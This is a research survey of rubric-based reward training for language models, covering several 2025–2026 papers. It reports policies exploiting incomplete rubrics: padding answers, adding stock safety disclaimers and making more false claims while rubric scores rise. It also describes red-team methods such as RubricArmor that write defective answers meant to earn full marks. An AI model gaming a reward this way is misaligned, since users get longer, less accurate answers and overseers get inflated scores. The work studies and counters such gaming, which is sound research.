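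To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the grader has to check. The next table shows each type's share of the weight and how often the policy met criteria of that type before and after training.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
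| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group. (The absence-based totals are about two points higher than the weighted averages of their two rows, but the direction of the change is the same.)

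With these weights, mistakes lower the score very little. The gain on presence-based criteria added about 13 points out of 100 to the average score. If the trained policy had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only about 4 points compared with the untrained model, so its score would still have risen by about 9.

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which carry 8.4% of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the rise in the total score. But the panel's rating for safety fell slightly. A sentence advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so a policy can learn to add it without learning when the advice is urgent.

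HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects on HealthBench consistent with this balance. The balance might explain why the rubric scores changed less, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free panel didn't see them. A more likely reason for the smaller fall in those ratings is that answers grew by a factor of only 1.7 on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 on the other prompts.

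#### Why errors are harder to list

Rubrics have this imbalance because their writers can turn the facts in a good reference answer into criteria, but usually don't know which mistakes the policy will make. The reference answer contains a limited number of facts, but each can go wrong in many ways. For example, an answer about ibuprofen might wrongly state that it lowers blood pressure, that it affects only older people, or that taking it with food removes the risk to the kidneys. A criterion against the first error would miss the other two.

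A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers all three, but it is much harder to grade, because the grader has to check every claim against its own knowledge instead of looking for a particular statement. It is also usually a single yes-or-no item, so after one false claim, a second or third doesn't lower the score any further.

Even a well-chosen criterion that warns against a specific error may have little effect, because many groups may contain no answer that makes the error. Every answer in such a group gets the same score on that criterion, so it cancels out. This may partly explain why removing the pitfalls from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference.

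Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as a form of overfitting. A rubric is one writer's estimate of what a good answer needs, and another writer would have produced a somewhat different one. A policy trained for long enough on a single rubric learns that rubric's peculiarities as well as the qualities any sensible rubric would include.

### Longer answers with more false claims

During the medical run with the stronger grader, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers also came to contain more factual claims and more false ones. At eight points in training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how these changes related to the criteria the policy met, using 500 prompts for length and 200 for claims.

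They first subtracted each prompt's average over the eight points to remove differences between prompts, which would otherwise hide the pattern. On a hard prompt the policy meets fewer criteria and also makes more errors, so across prompts, meeting more criteria can seem to go with fewer errors. The correlations below concern changes on the same prompt during training.

| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
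|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | +0.525 | −0.005 |
| Number of claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Number of false claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer and made more claims. They contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. The simplest reading is that the added claims were about as reliable as the rest. They can still do harm, because more claims mean more chances for an error, and a patient who acts on a false claim gets little benefit from the true ones around it. If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of being free of errors, while one with 28 claims has a 24% chance.

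This also suggests how an omission in a rubric can reduce accuracy even though true sentences are no harder to produce than false ones. The policy earns points by making more claims, and some of these turn out to be false, even if the rubric doesn't favour false claims.

### Other explanations

The correlations are weak evidence of a cause. A correlation of 0.204 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in false claims, and the correlation on HealthBench is 0.071. More importantly, any two things that rise steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Subtracting each prompt's average doesn't remove this shared trend. Also subtracting the average at each point in training would remove it, and would test whether prompts with larger than usual rubric gains also had larger than usual increases in false claims.

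The rubric-free graders weren't neutral about length either. They were instructed to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also rated conciseness before giving an overall score. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with one or two false claims earning a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. An answer three times as long with the same share of false claims will therefore tend to get a lower rating, so the fall of 0.85 in factual correctness doesn't show that the policy lost factual knowledge.

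Graders can prefer longer or shorter answers even without such instructions. If the panel favoured long answers, the trained model would have benefited, and the case against it would be stronger than the ratings suggest. If the panel favoured short ones, that preference would explain part of the reversal. Wang and colleagues checked their own reference reward for such a preference and found that the shorter answer won 55.6% of pairs. They also found that longer answers scored slightly higher on this reference when a Qwen policy wrote them, and lower when a Llama policy did. They suspect that the Qwen policy elaborates while the Llama policy pads, so a grader that simply penalised length would treat the two alike.

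The panel's agreement with human experts on individual criteria doesn't show whether doctors or patients would also prefer the shorter answers overall. Someone who wants a thorough explanation might prefer the trained model's answers, despite their 2.80 rating for conciseness.

Quality probably did fall, since conciseness and relevance dropped so much and the results were consistent across all three panel models. Missing penalties are a plausible but unproven cause.

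#### A controlled test

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights and adding criteria against particular errors as next steps. A controlled test could train the same policy on the same prompts with the same grader, and change only the share of the weight on absence-based criteria, for example to 10%, 25% or 50%. A second set of runs would also limit answers to the untrained model's average length. If longer answers cause the false claims, the limit should reduce them at every weighting. If missing penalties matter apart from length, false claims should also become rarer among answers of equal length as the absence-based weight rises.

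Each setting would need several training runs, because differences between runs can be as large as the effects being measured. Physicians who don't know which model wrote each answer could count the false claims in each and choose the answer they would rather give a patient. This would avoid relying on graders whose instructions already favour short answers.

Another test would remove one criterion from a random half of the rubrics, train on the result, and compare how often the answers meet that criterion in each half. If the policy improves almost as much where the criterion is missing, it has learned the quality from the rest of the training, and an occasional gap does little harm. If it improves only where the criterion is present, each omission matters. The result may well differ between criteria. A policy could learn to warn about blood pressure from other prompts about painkillers,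 but removing every criterion like F might have no visible effect until the policy starts recommending overdoses.

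## How can gaps in a rubric be closed?

The ibuprofen rubric leaves out some useful advice, such as not taking ibuprofen while dehydrated, and it doesn't penalise padding or most false claims. A rubric writer who notices the missing advice can add it as a seventh criterion. False claims are harder to cover because nobody can list them all in advance.

Some researchers test the rubric on sample answers and improve it before training. Others revise it during training as the policy's behavior changes, or keep the criteria and change how the reward uses them. Any of these methods can raise a policy's score on the rubric it was trained on. To show that the answers improved, researchers need a test with different criteria, and preferably a different grader.

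### Splitting criteria that are too easy to meet

A criterion that nearly every answer meets does little to distinguish between them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), that breaks such criteria into narrower ones. In the paper's main tests, GPT-4o reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four of its own and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes an initial rubric. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, GPT-4o has to split it.

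Suppose five of eight sample answers to the ibuprofen question mention the kidney risk. GPT-4o might split criterion A into one criterion about dehydration and another about diuretics, which make the body lose water and add to the strain on the kidneys. The rubric would then reward advice it used to omit. But both new criteria are presence-based, as A was, so the split would not help the rubric penalize false claims.

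One filter removes new criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The other removes any criterion that favours an answer by Llama3-8B, a small model, over one by GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and nearly all of the growth came in the first three rounds.

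Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with a known preference. They used 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and 10,200 pairs that people had compared, from a collection called PPE. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the preferred answer.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
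| Written with eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the prompt alone made GPT-4o less accurate than having no rubric, and less accurate than chance on JudgeBench. Shen and colleagues blame noise from generic criteria, but noise would only pull accuracy towards 50%, so something else must have pushed it lower. Ties could explain the result if they counted as errors, because a coarse rubric often gives both answers the same score. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later gave each tie half a point and found that rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone reached 61.5% on JudgeBench. The harm from such rubrics may therefore depend a good deal on the set-up.

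Much of RRD's advantage on JudgeBench comes from the sample answers. With equal weights, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.4% when all the samples came from GPT-4o. Splitting and filtering added only 3.2 points over a rubric that GPT-4o wrote in one pass with the same samples. On PPE they added 6.5 points, which is stronger evidence because PPE has about thirty times as many pairs and its preferences came from people.

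#### Does the policy improve too?

Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B on 4,000 prompts from real conversations. Training reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods.

These figures are weak evidence of quality, because each policy's reward apparently came from its own method's rubrics. Splitting the easy criteria lowers the starting score and leaves more room for improvement. A score that starts at 0.25 can rise by 160% to 0.65, while one that starts at 0.80 can rise by at most 25%.

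BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills, uses the same criteria for every policy. The Qwen model scored 77.9% before training, 79.2% after training on rubrics written once with sample answers, and 82.8% after training on RRD rubrics with adjusted weights. For the Llama model, the figures were 67.0%, 66.9% and 71.1%. These results are better evidence, although BiGGen Bench also grades answers against criteria for each prompt, which favours policies that have learned to cover a list. On HealthBench-Hard, the Qwen model gained 12.5 points in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy.

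#### When the stronger model's answer is worse

The most doubtful part of the method is the filter that treats GPT-4o's answers as better than Llama3-8B's. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail on subjects where people prefer caution, brevity, admitted uncertainty or a refusal. If GPT-4o writes a longer answer with one false claim, the filter could remove the criterion that penalises that claim. They recommend turning the filter off for such subjects or comparing against several strong models.

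Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this problem may be real. They tested RRD with equal weights, using a different model to write the rubrics. Compared with rubrics written from the prompt alone, RRD raised accuracy on JudgeBench's reasoning questions from 53.7% to 67.8%. But it lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 80.9% on a set of safety questions and from 64.4% to 60.0% on ordinary chat. The loss on safety could be explained by the filter discarding criteria that reward caution, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

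### Comparing the best answers

A rubric with twenty criteria can still fail to separate an excellent answer from a good one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors in scoring the best answers do the most damage in training. They start from the ideal case of reinforcement fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from the original policy. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

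Let an answer's true quality be its rank among the original policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Assume that rewards are also spread evenly from 0 to 1 and depend only on quality, though they may put the answers in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with reward $u$, the average quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

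This is also the probability that the trained policy's answer beats a random answer from the original policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward gives 90.0%. If the reward ranks the worse half of the answers in exactly the wrong order, the probability is still 89.8%, because the trained policy almost never writes those answers. If it ranks the better half in the wrong order, the probability falls to about 60%.

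The argument explains why fine distinctions among the best answers matter, but it doesn't cover padding. It relies on equally good answers earning equal rewards, which doesn't happen when a rubric favours long answers.

Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 write a rubric from the prompt, then use it to score a pool of strong models' answers. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes the two highest-scoring answers and changes the rubric to reflect the difference. The process repeats with the new rubric. In one example, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

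The quality of the compared answers mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with each kind of rubric and tested it on HealthBench. The model scored 0.300 with the initial rubrics, 0.291 with rubrics revised after GPT-4.1 compared one pair of good answers, and 0.316 when the pair was excellent. Using four pairs of excellent answers from a varied set of models raised the score to 0.351. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so this gain doesn't depend on GPT-4.1's criteria for a good answer, but HealthBench still measures how well answers meet a checklist.

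The policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B also rose, from 21.7% to 34.4%, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged those comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences in taste between writer and judge wouldn't affect the results. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, and someone else's might differ.

In longer training runs, the win rate and HealthBench score eventually fell with both sets of rubrics, but much later with the refined ones. One possible reason for the decline is that excellent answers contain few mistakes to learn from. A language model sorted the changes to the medical rubrics by type, and only 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions. Comparisons of merely good answers produced more of these changes than comparisons of excellent ones.

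It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues' method or RRD writes better rubrics. With GPT-4o as the judge, Shen and colleagues found 67.6% accuracy on JudgeBench for Zhang and colleagues' method and 70.0% for RRD with equal weights. Yang and colleagues found the reverse, with average accuracy across nine sets of answer pairs of 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 72.1% for RRD. In both papers, the researchers' own method scored highest.

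### Looking for bad answers that score full marks

Yang and colleagues look for mistakes directly, by having a language model write bad answers that the rubric fails to catch. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written from the prompt alone and repeats the following steps:

1. A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. A grader checks that the answer really earns full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that the defect exists and makes the answer much worse.
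3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision takes effect only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The revision process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In a simple example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks, so the revised rubric adds a check on the city's location.

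RubricArmor averaged 77.1% on the nine sets of answer pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone. The average fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect.

The size of the gain also depends on which model the method uses. On JudgeBench, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite improved from 62.1% to 73.6%, but GLM-5.1 improved only from 85.4% to 86.3%, since its initial rubrics were already good.

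The preferences in these test sets came from outside RubricArmor. Yang and colleagues also tested RubricArmor's effect on training by training three policies on 2,000 prompts and comparing them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which judges whole answers and corrects for length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 28.9% of comparisons before training, 30.2% after training on initial rubrics, 31.9% with Zhang and colleagues' method and 33.6% with RubricArmor. For Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor led the next-best method by only 0.3 points. These comparisons don't use the training rubrics, so they are more independent than BiGGen Bench or HealthBench, but GPT-4.1 was the only judge.

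RubricArmor needs several model calls for every prompt in every round, although this process runs only once, before training. Yang and colleagues also warn that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. If the judge marks a sensible warning as a defect, the revised rubric will penalise good answers.

The larger limitation is that each attack exposes one defect. A repair that catches one false claim about lisinopril can still miss another. The average JudgeBench rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most repairs must have sharpened or replaced existing criteria.

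Researchers can also use the same kind of attack to compare ways of writing rubrics. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), GPT-4o was given 400 prompts with two rubrics each. For each rubric, it tried to write a poor answer that still satisfied the rubric, then rated the answer from 0 to 10. A rubric has few gaps if even a deliberately poor answer has to be fairly good to satisfy it. The measure depends heavily on GPT-4o, which both wrote and rated the answers.

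### Revising the rubric during training

Over hundreds of training steps, a policy may develop habits that no attacker anticipated. Several methods therefore use the policy's own answers to revise the rubric during training.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that update rubrics during training. OnlineRubrics, by Rezaei and colleagues, compares the policy's current answers with those of a control policy at every step and adds criteria based on the differences. DR Tulu, a deep-research system, updates its rubrics to reward useful content found by searching and penalise undesirable behaviour seen in the policy's answers. Both methods can penalise mistakes the policy actually makes, but they need extra model calls throughout training.

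Ryu and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics on the medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then had GPT-5.4, which took no part in the training, compare its answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric. The trained model won 3.1% of comparisons when trained with the ordinary rubric score and 10.6% when trained with OnlineRubrics. It met 40.4% of absence-based criteria before training, 37.2% after training with the ordinary score and 36.9% after training with OnlineRubrics, so the added criteria didn't reverse this decline. However, OnlineRubrics was a rival to Ryu and colleagues' own method, and they used the untrained model as its control policy for simplicity. A different control policy might have done better.

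#### Scores that change their meaning

Changing the rubric makes scores hard to compare over time. Suppose the policy's answer to the ibuprofen question earns 17 of 20 points (0.85) at step 100. The developers then add a five-point criterion about dehydration, which lowers the same answer's score to 17 of 25 (0.68). By step 200 the policy has learned to suggest paracetamol as well, and its answer earns 20 of 25 (0.80). The recorded score is lower than at step 100, even though the answer has improved.

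Changing the rubric during training doesn't disturb the GRPO update as long as every answer in a group is graded with the same rubric, but it makes the training curve useless for judging progress. Developers can track progress by scoring every saved copy of the policy with one fixed rubric, or by regrading old answers whenever the rubric changes. A fixed external test is better still, because even an unchanged rubric doesn't measure what it omits.

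*AMARIS* (2026) keeps a set of anchor criteria alongside an adaptive set that a model can change. The model is instructed to make changes when the policy has mastered the current criteria or stopped improving, and to avoid drastic changes while the policy is learning well, since they could destabilise the policy.

#### Revising the wording and the weights

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises vague criteria between stages of training. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to come back for check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion is meant to check that the answer asks where the patient lives, but the grader gives credit to an answer that only says guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon found that graders often gave such credit even when an answer no longer contained the required content. Changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks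 for the patient's location" makes this mistake harder to make.

In MetaRubric, a model reads the policy's answers and proposes new wording for a criterion. The change is accepted only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference graders on a separate set of answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement is the same. These checks prevent the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does. They also mean that MetaRubric can make "mentions the kidney risk" more precise but can't add a missing warning about dehydration.

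MetaRubric also gives more weight to requirements that the policy often fails. It groups criteria of similar importance and function, and multiplies the weights in group $g$ by $e^{\tau_g}$. After each stage it updates

$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L)$$

where $L_g$ is the group's failure rate, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, a group that fails 60% of the time when the average is 40% gains about 22% in weight. Limits on the changes prevent an optional detail from outweighing an essential requirement. A separate check during training gives a criterion credit only if the answer contains the required content and supports it.

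Fan and Yoon's most independent test is PubMedQA, in which a model reads a medical abstract and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. Each question has a known answer, so the score doesn't depend on a rubric. The table's middle column shows the best result among four versions of the GRPO update that leave the rubric unchanged.

| Policy | Ordinary GRPO | Best version without adaptation | MetaRubric |
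|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

Fan and Yoon report gains of 6 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO and 0.2 to 1.8 points over the best alternative. Most of the gain over GRPO is therefore available without changing the rubric. Each result comes from a single training run.

Their other experiments are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard when trained with MetaRubric. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights but keeping the other parts of the method lowered this to about 9.9, below the 10.6 of ordinary GRPO. Training a new policy on the final version of the rubric gave 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. Fan and Yoon think the sequence of revisions matters, because a rubric that suits a policy late in training may not suit one at the start. Differences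 between runs could also explain these results. If Fan and Yoon are right, developers can't simply reuse the final rubric to train the next model.

### Penalising padding and false claims

Rubric writers can avoid listing every mistake by adding general criteria to all their rubrics. Ryu and colleagues note that Viswanathan and colleagues did this after a policy trained on checklists began to write long preambles. The added criteria penalised excessive and off-topic content.

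Ryu and colleagues tried two such criteria, one requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and the other every claim to be correct. On the medical prompts, these raised the trained model's win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%. In another run, a language model increased the weights of the absence-based criteria already in the rubric, and the win rate was 8.5%.

General criteria may have so little effect because each is scored once for the whole answer, so false claims after the first don't lower the score further. If every answer in a group contains a false claim, the criterion affects all their scores equally and doesn't distinguish between them. Increasing its weight doesn't solve either problem.

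Ryu and colleagues propose a reward called FORK, which judges the answer roughly one sentence at a time. They treat the ordinary rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that the answer includes. FORK combines this with precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

To decide whether a sentence is necessary, the grader finds the sentences that help to meet each criterion and divides one credit per criterion equally among them. A single sentence telling the reader to see a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen earns one credit from criterion D and one from E, but if four sentences give this advice, each earns only half a credit in total. The grader sets a threshold for each answer, and sentences with fewer credits count as unnecessary. If the threshold is 0.6, all four sentences count as unnecessary, even though the reader needs one of them.

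The grader separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct. If $n$ is the number of sentences, and $N_i$ and $C_i$ are 1 when sentence $i$ is necessary and correct, precision is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

The reward combines precision with recall $R$ in a weighted harmonic mean called the $F_\beta$ score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to recall, and one below 1 gives more weight to precision. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty in Zhang and colleagues' formula.) If either precision or recall is close to zero, the reward is too, however high the other is.

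Suppose answer 1 to the ibuprofen question has three sentences, one on the kidney risk, one on blood pressure and one on seeing a pharmacist first. The formula uses only positive weights, so it excludes F, and the answer earns 13 of 16 points. The table shows the effect of adding other sentences, with $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
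| With a sentence suggesting paracetamol | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With the same sentence and four false claims | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| With a warning about dehydration | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

For the answer with four false claims, the ordinary score would rise from 0.81 to 1.00, while FORK's reward would fall from 0.90 to 0.67. Four true but irrelevant sentences would have the same effect.

#### How much does precision help?

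Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with the other rewards on the medical prompts. They also tried a reward in which the grader chooses between the policy's answer and the untrained model's answer, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together rather than summing criteria. GPT-5.4 graded the results.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against untrained model | Average length |
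|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in recall and more than doubled the precision achieved with the ordinary score. With $\beta = 1.25$, recall reached 35.8%, the same as with the ordinary score, and precision was 49.0%. This version also met more absence-based criteria than the untrained model, 42.9% against 40.4%. However, the simple overall preference had almost the same win rate as FORK, so FORK's main advantage over it is that its answers cover more of the rubric.

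The grader for these tests was independent of training, but the instructions for the win rates gave FORK an advantage because they favoured short, accurate answers, which FORK also rewards. Ryu and colleagues took the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free comparisons, where they already favoured such answers.

When Ryu and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with instructions from Rezaei and colleagues, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8%. Another version of FORK, which measures precision with criteria written for each prompt before training, went from 20.7% to 88.6%, though the trained model was the same. Ryu and colleagues didn't retest the ordinary rubric score because it had already done so badly. Its win rate of 3.1% might also have been very different with the new instructions. Human readers would have to settle which answers are better.

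FORK also gives the grader more work, because it has to match sentences to criteria and check the facts in every answer during training. The grader model that Ryu and colleagues chose was only moderately good at judging necessity. Its verdicts on necessity had a correlation of 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

#### When useful advice counts as padding

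The last row of the ibuprofen table shows a more basic problem. The warning about dehydration is true and could protect the patient's kidneys, but no criterion covers it, so FORK counts it as unnecessary and lowers the reward from 0.90 to 0.78. The ordinary score stays at 0.81. With FORK, an incomplete rubric therefore penalizes the policy for including such a warning, rather than just failing to reward it.

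Raising $\beta$ reduces this penalty but also the penalty for padding. With $\beta = 2$, the answer with four false claims would earn 0.83, almost as much as the 0.84 for the original three sentences. When Ryu and colleagues trained a policy with $\beta = 2$, precision fell to 43.6% and recall was no higher than with 1.25. Completing the rubric before training, with a method such as RRD, would deal with the cause. The dehydration warning would then count as necessary, while the false claims would still reduce the policy's reward.

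## When are correlated criteria a problem?

Criteria D and E of the ibuprofen rubric both require the answer to recommend professional advice, and each of the four answers got the same verdict on D as on E. Deleting E changes the scores as follows.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points with E (out of 20) | 17 | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Advantage with E | +1.18 | −0.29 | −1.47 | +0.59 |
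| Points without E (out of 18) | 15 | 12 | 6 | 13 |
| Advantage without E | +1.04 | +0.15 | −1.64 | +0.45 |

The group's average falls from 13 points to 11.5, so answer 2 moves from one point below average to half a point above it. Training now reinforces answer 2 instead of discouraging it, although neither the answer nor the verdicts on the other criteria have changed.

Neither result is wrong in itself. For these answers, D and E together act exactly like a single criterion with a weight of 4. A developer might well decide that professional advice deserves as many points as the blood pressure warning, but here the rubric's writer doubled the value of that advice by accident, by giving two criteria a weight of 2 each.

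### Why verdicts agree

Criteria are correlated when answers that score well on one also tend to score well on the others. Correlation has at least four possible causes, and only some of them are harmful.

A rubric may repeat a criterion, as with D and E. *Many Voices, One Reward* notes that language models sometimes write the same criterion twice in one rubric. Criteria can also overlap without sharing any words, as with the acidosis patient's bicarbonate formula and the steps of its calculation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that an ordinary weighted sum doesn't account for such dependencies.

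Criteria may also correlate because good answers share an underlying quality. A policy that has learned the pharmacology of ibuprofen will tend to mention both the kidneys and blood pressure, while one that hasn't will tend to miss both. A and B then correlate even though they check different facts, and the correlation reflects a real difference between the answers.

The grader can also cause criteria to correlate. It may give a fluent, well-organised answer the benefit of the doubt on several criteria, which researchers in educational measurement call a halo effect.

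Finally, the policy may tend to produce two features together. Suppose it ends most answers about painkillers with a stock paragraph that suggests paracetamol and tells the reader to see a pharmacist. C and D would then correlate, but only because of that paragraph. Another policy, or this one after more training, might include one piece of advice without the other.

### The effective number of criteria

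The variance of a weighted sum shows what correlation does to a rubric score. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and its verdicts have standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$, the variance of the total is

$$\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{j<k} w_j w_k\, r_{jk}\,\sigma_j\sigma_k$$

Three of the four ibuprofen answers meet D, so the verdicts on D have a variance of 0.1875. With a weight of 2, D contributes 0.75 to the variance of the total, and E contributes another 0.75. Because the two correlate perfectly, the second sum adds another 1.5. The pair therefore contributes 3.0, twice what it would contribute if D and E were uncorrelated.

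The same formula applies to the grader's errors. Take $K$ equally weighted criteria whose errors all have the same variance, and let the errors on any two have correlation $r$. As with several graders that share their mistakes, averaging then reduces the noise only as much as a smaller number of criteria with independent errors would:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

With five criteria and a correlation of $r = 0.6$, the effective number of criteria is about 1.5. Using twenty criteria would raise it only to about 1.6, and it cannot exceed $1/r$, or about 1.7, however many are added.

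Correlated errors can affect training substantially. Suppose the grader gets each verdict on A to E wrong 10% of the time, equally often in either direction. The error in an answer's total then has a standard deviation of 2.4 points if the errors are independent and 4.2 points if they have a correlation of 0.6. Zheng and colleagues' formula gives answer 4, whose correct total is two points above average, an advantage with the right sign about 83% of the time when the errors are independent and 71% when they are correlated.

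This calculation applies only to correlated errors. Suppose instead that each criterion's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, with variances of 0.6 and 0.4. Any two criteria again have a correlation of 0.6, but now it comes entirely from quality, which the rubric is supposed to measure. Averaging five criteria leaves the variance from quality at 0.60 and reduces the error variance to 0.08, so quality accounts for 88% of the variance in the average.

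If a halo effect produces the same correlation, 88% of the variance in the average comes from the grader's general impression. Because the correlations are identical in both cases, telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as expert verdicts or results from changing how the grader works.

### Five criteria for consulting reports

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three AI research agents on 70 management consulting tasks. For each of the 210 responses, a former consultant gave a score from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance and focus, execution precision, and format. A senior consultant had reviewed the criteria to make them mutually exclusive.

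Scores on the five criteria still correlated strongly, with an average correlation of about 0.60. The correlations ranged from 0.45, between data integrity and format, to 0.74, between data integrity and execution precision. Asthana and colleagues read the average as a sign that the five criteria measure two or three underlying factors. If shared errors caused all of the correlation, the five criteria would reduce noise only as much as 1.5 independent ones.

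Some of the correlation clearly comes from responses that failed completely. One agent, o3-deep-research, received 35 zeros across seven responses, so each of those responses must have scored zero on all five criteria. Complete failures raise every correlation, but they are little evidence of whether the criteria can distinguish between usable reports. A halo effect may also have contributed, because a single expert gave all five scores for each response. A second expert checked the scores but did not grade the response from scratch.

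Asthana and colleagues argue that the benchmark needs all five criteria even though they are correlated. The benchmark accepts a response if it passes at least 80% of a set of yes-or-no checks, averages at least 2.5 on the five criteria and has no zeros. They looked for responses that passed enough checks but scored below 2 on exactly one criterion. They found 12, and the weak criterion was execution precision in five, data integrity in four and format in three. They conclude that without these three criteria, the benchmark would have wrongly accepted all 12.

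That conclusion goes too far, because a response with one low score and mostly 2s otherwise would still have averaged less than 2.5. Neither analytical rigour nor relevance was ever the only weak criterion. Asthana and colleagues defend both criteria because their scores correlate with acceptance, but acceptance depends on those same scores, so even a redundant criterion would correlate with it.

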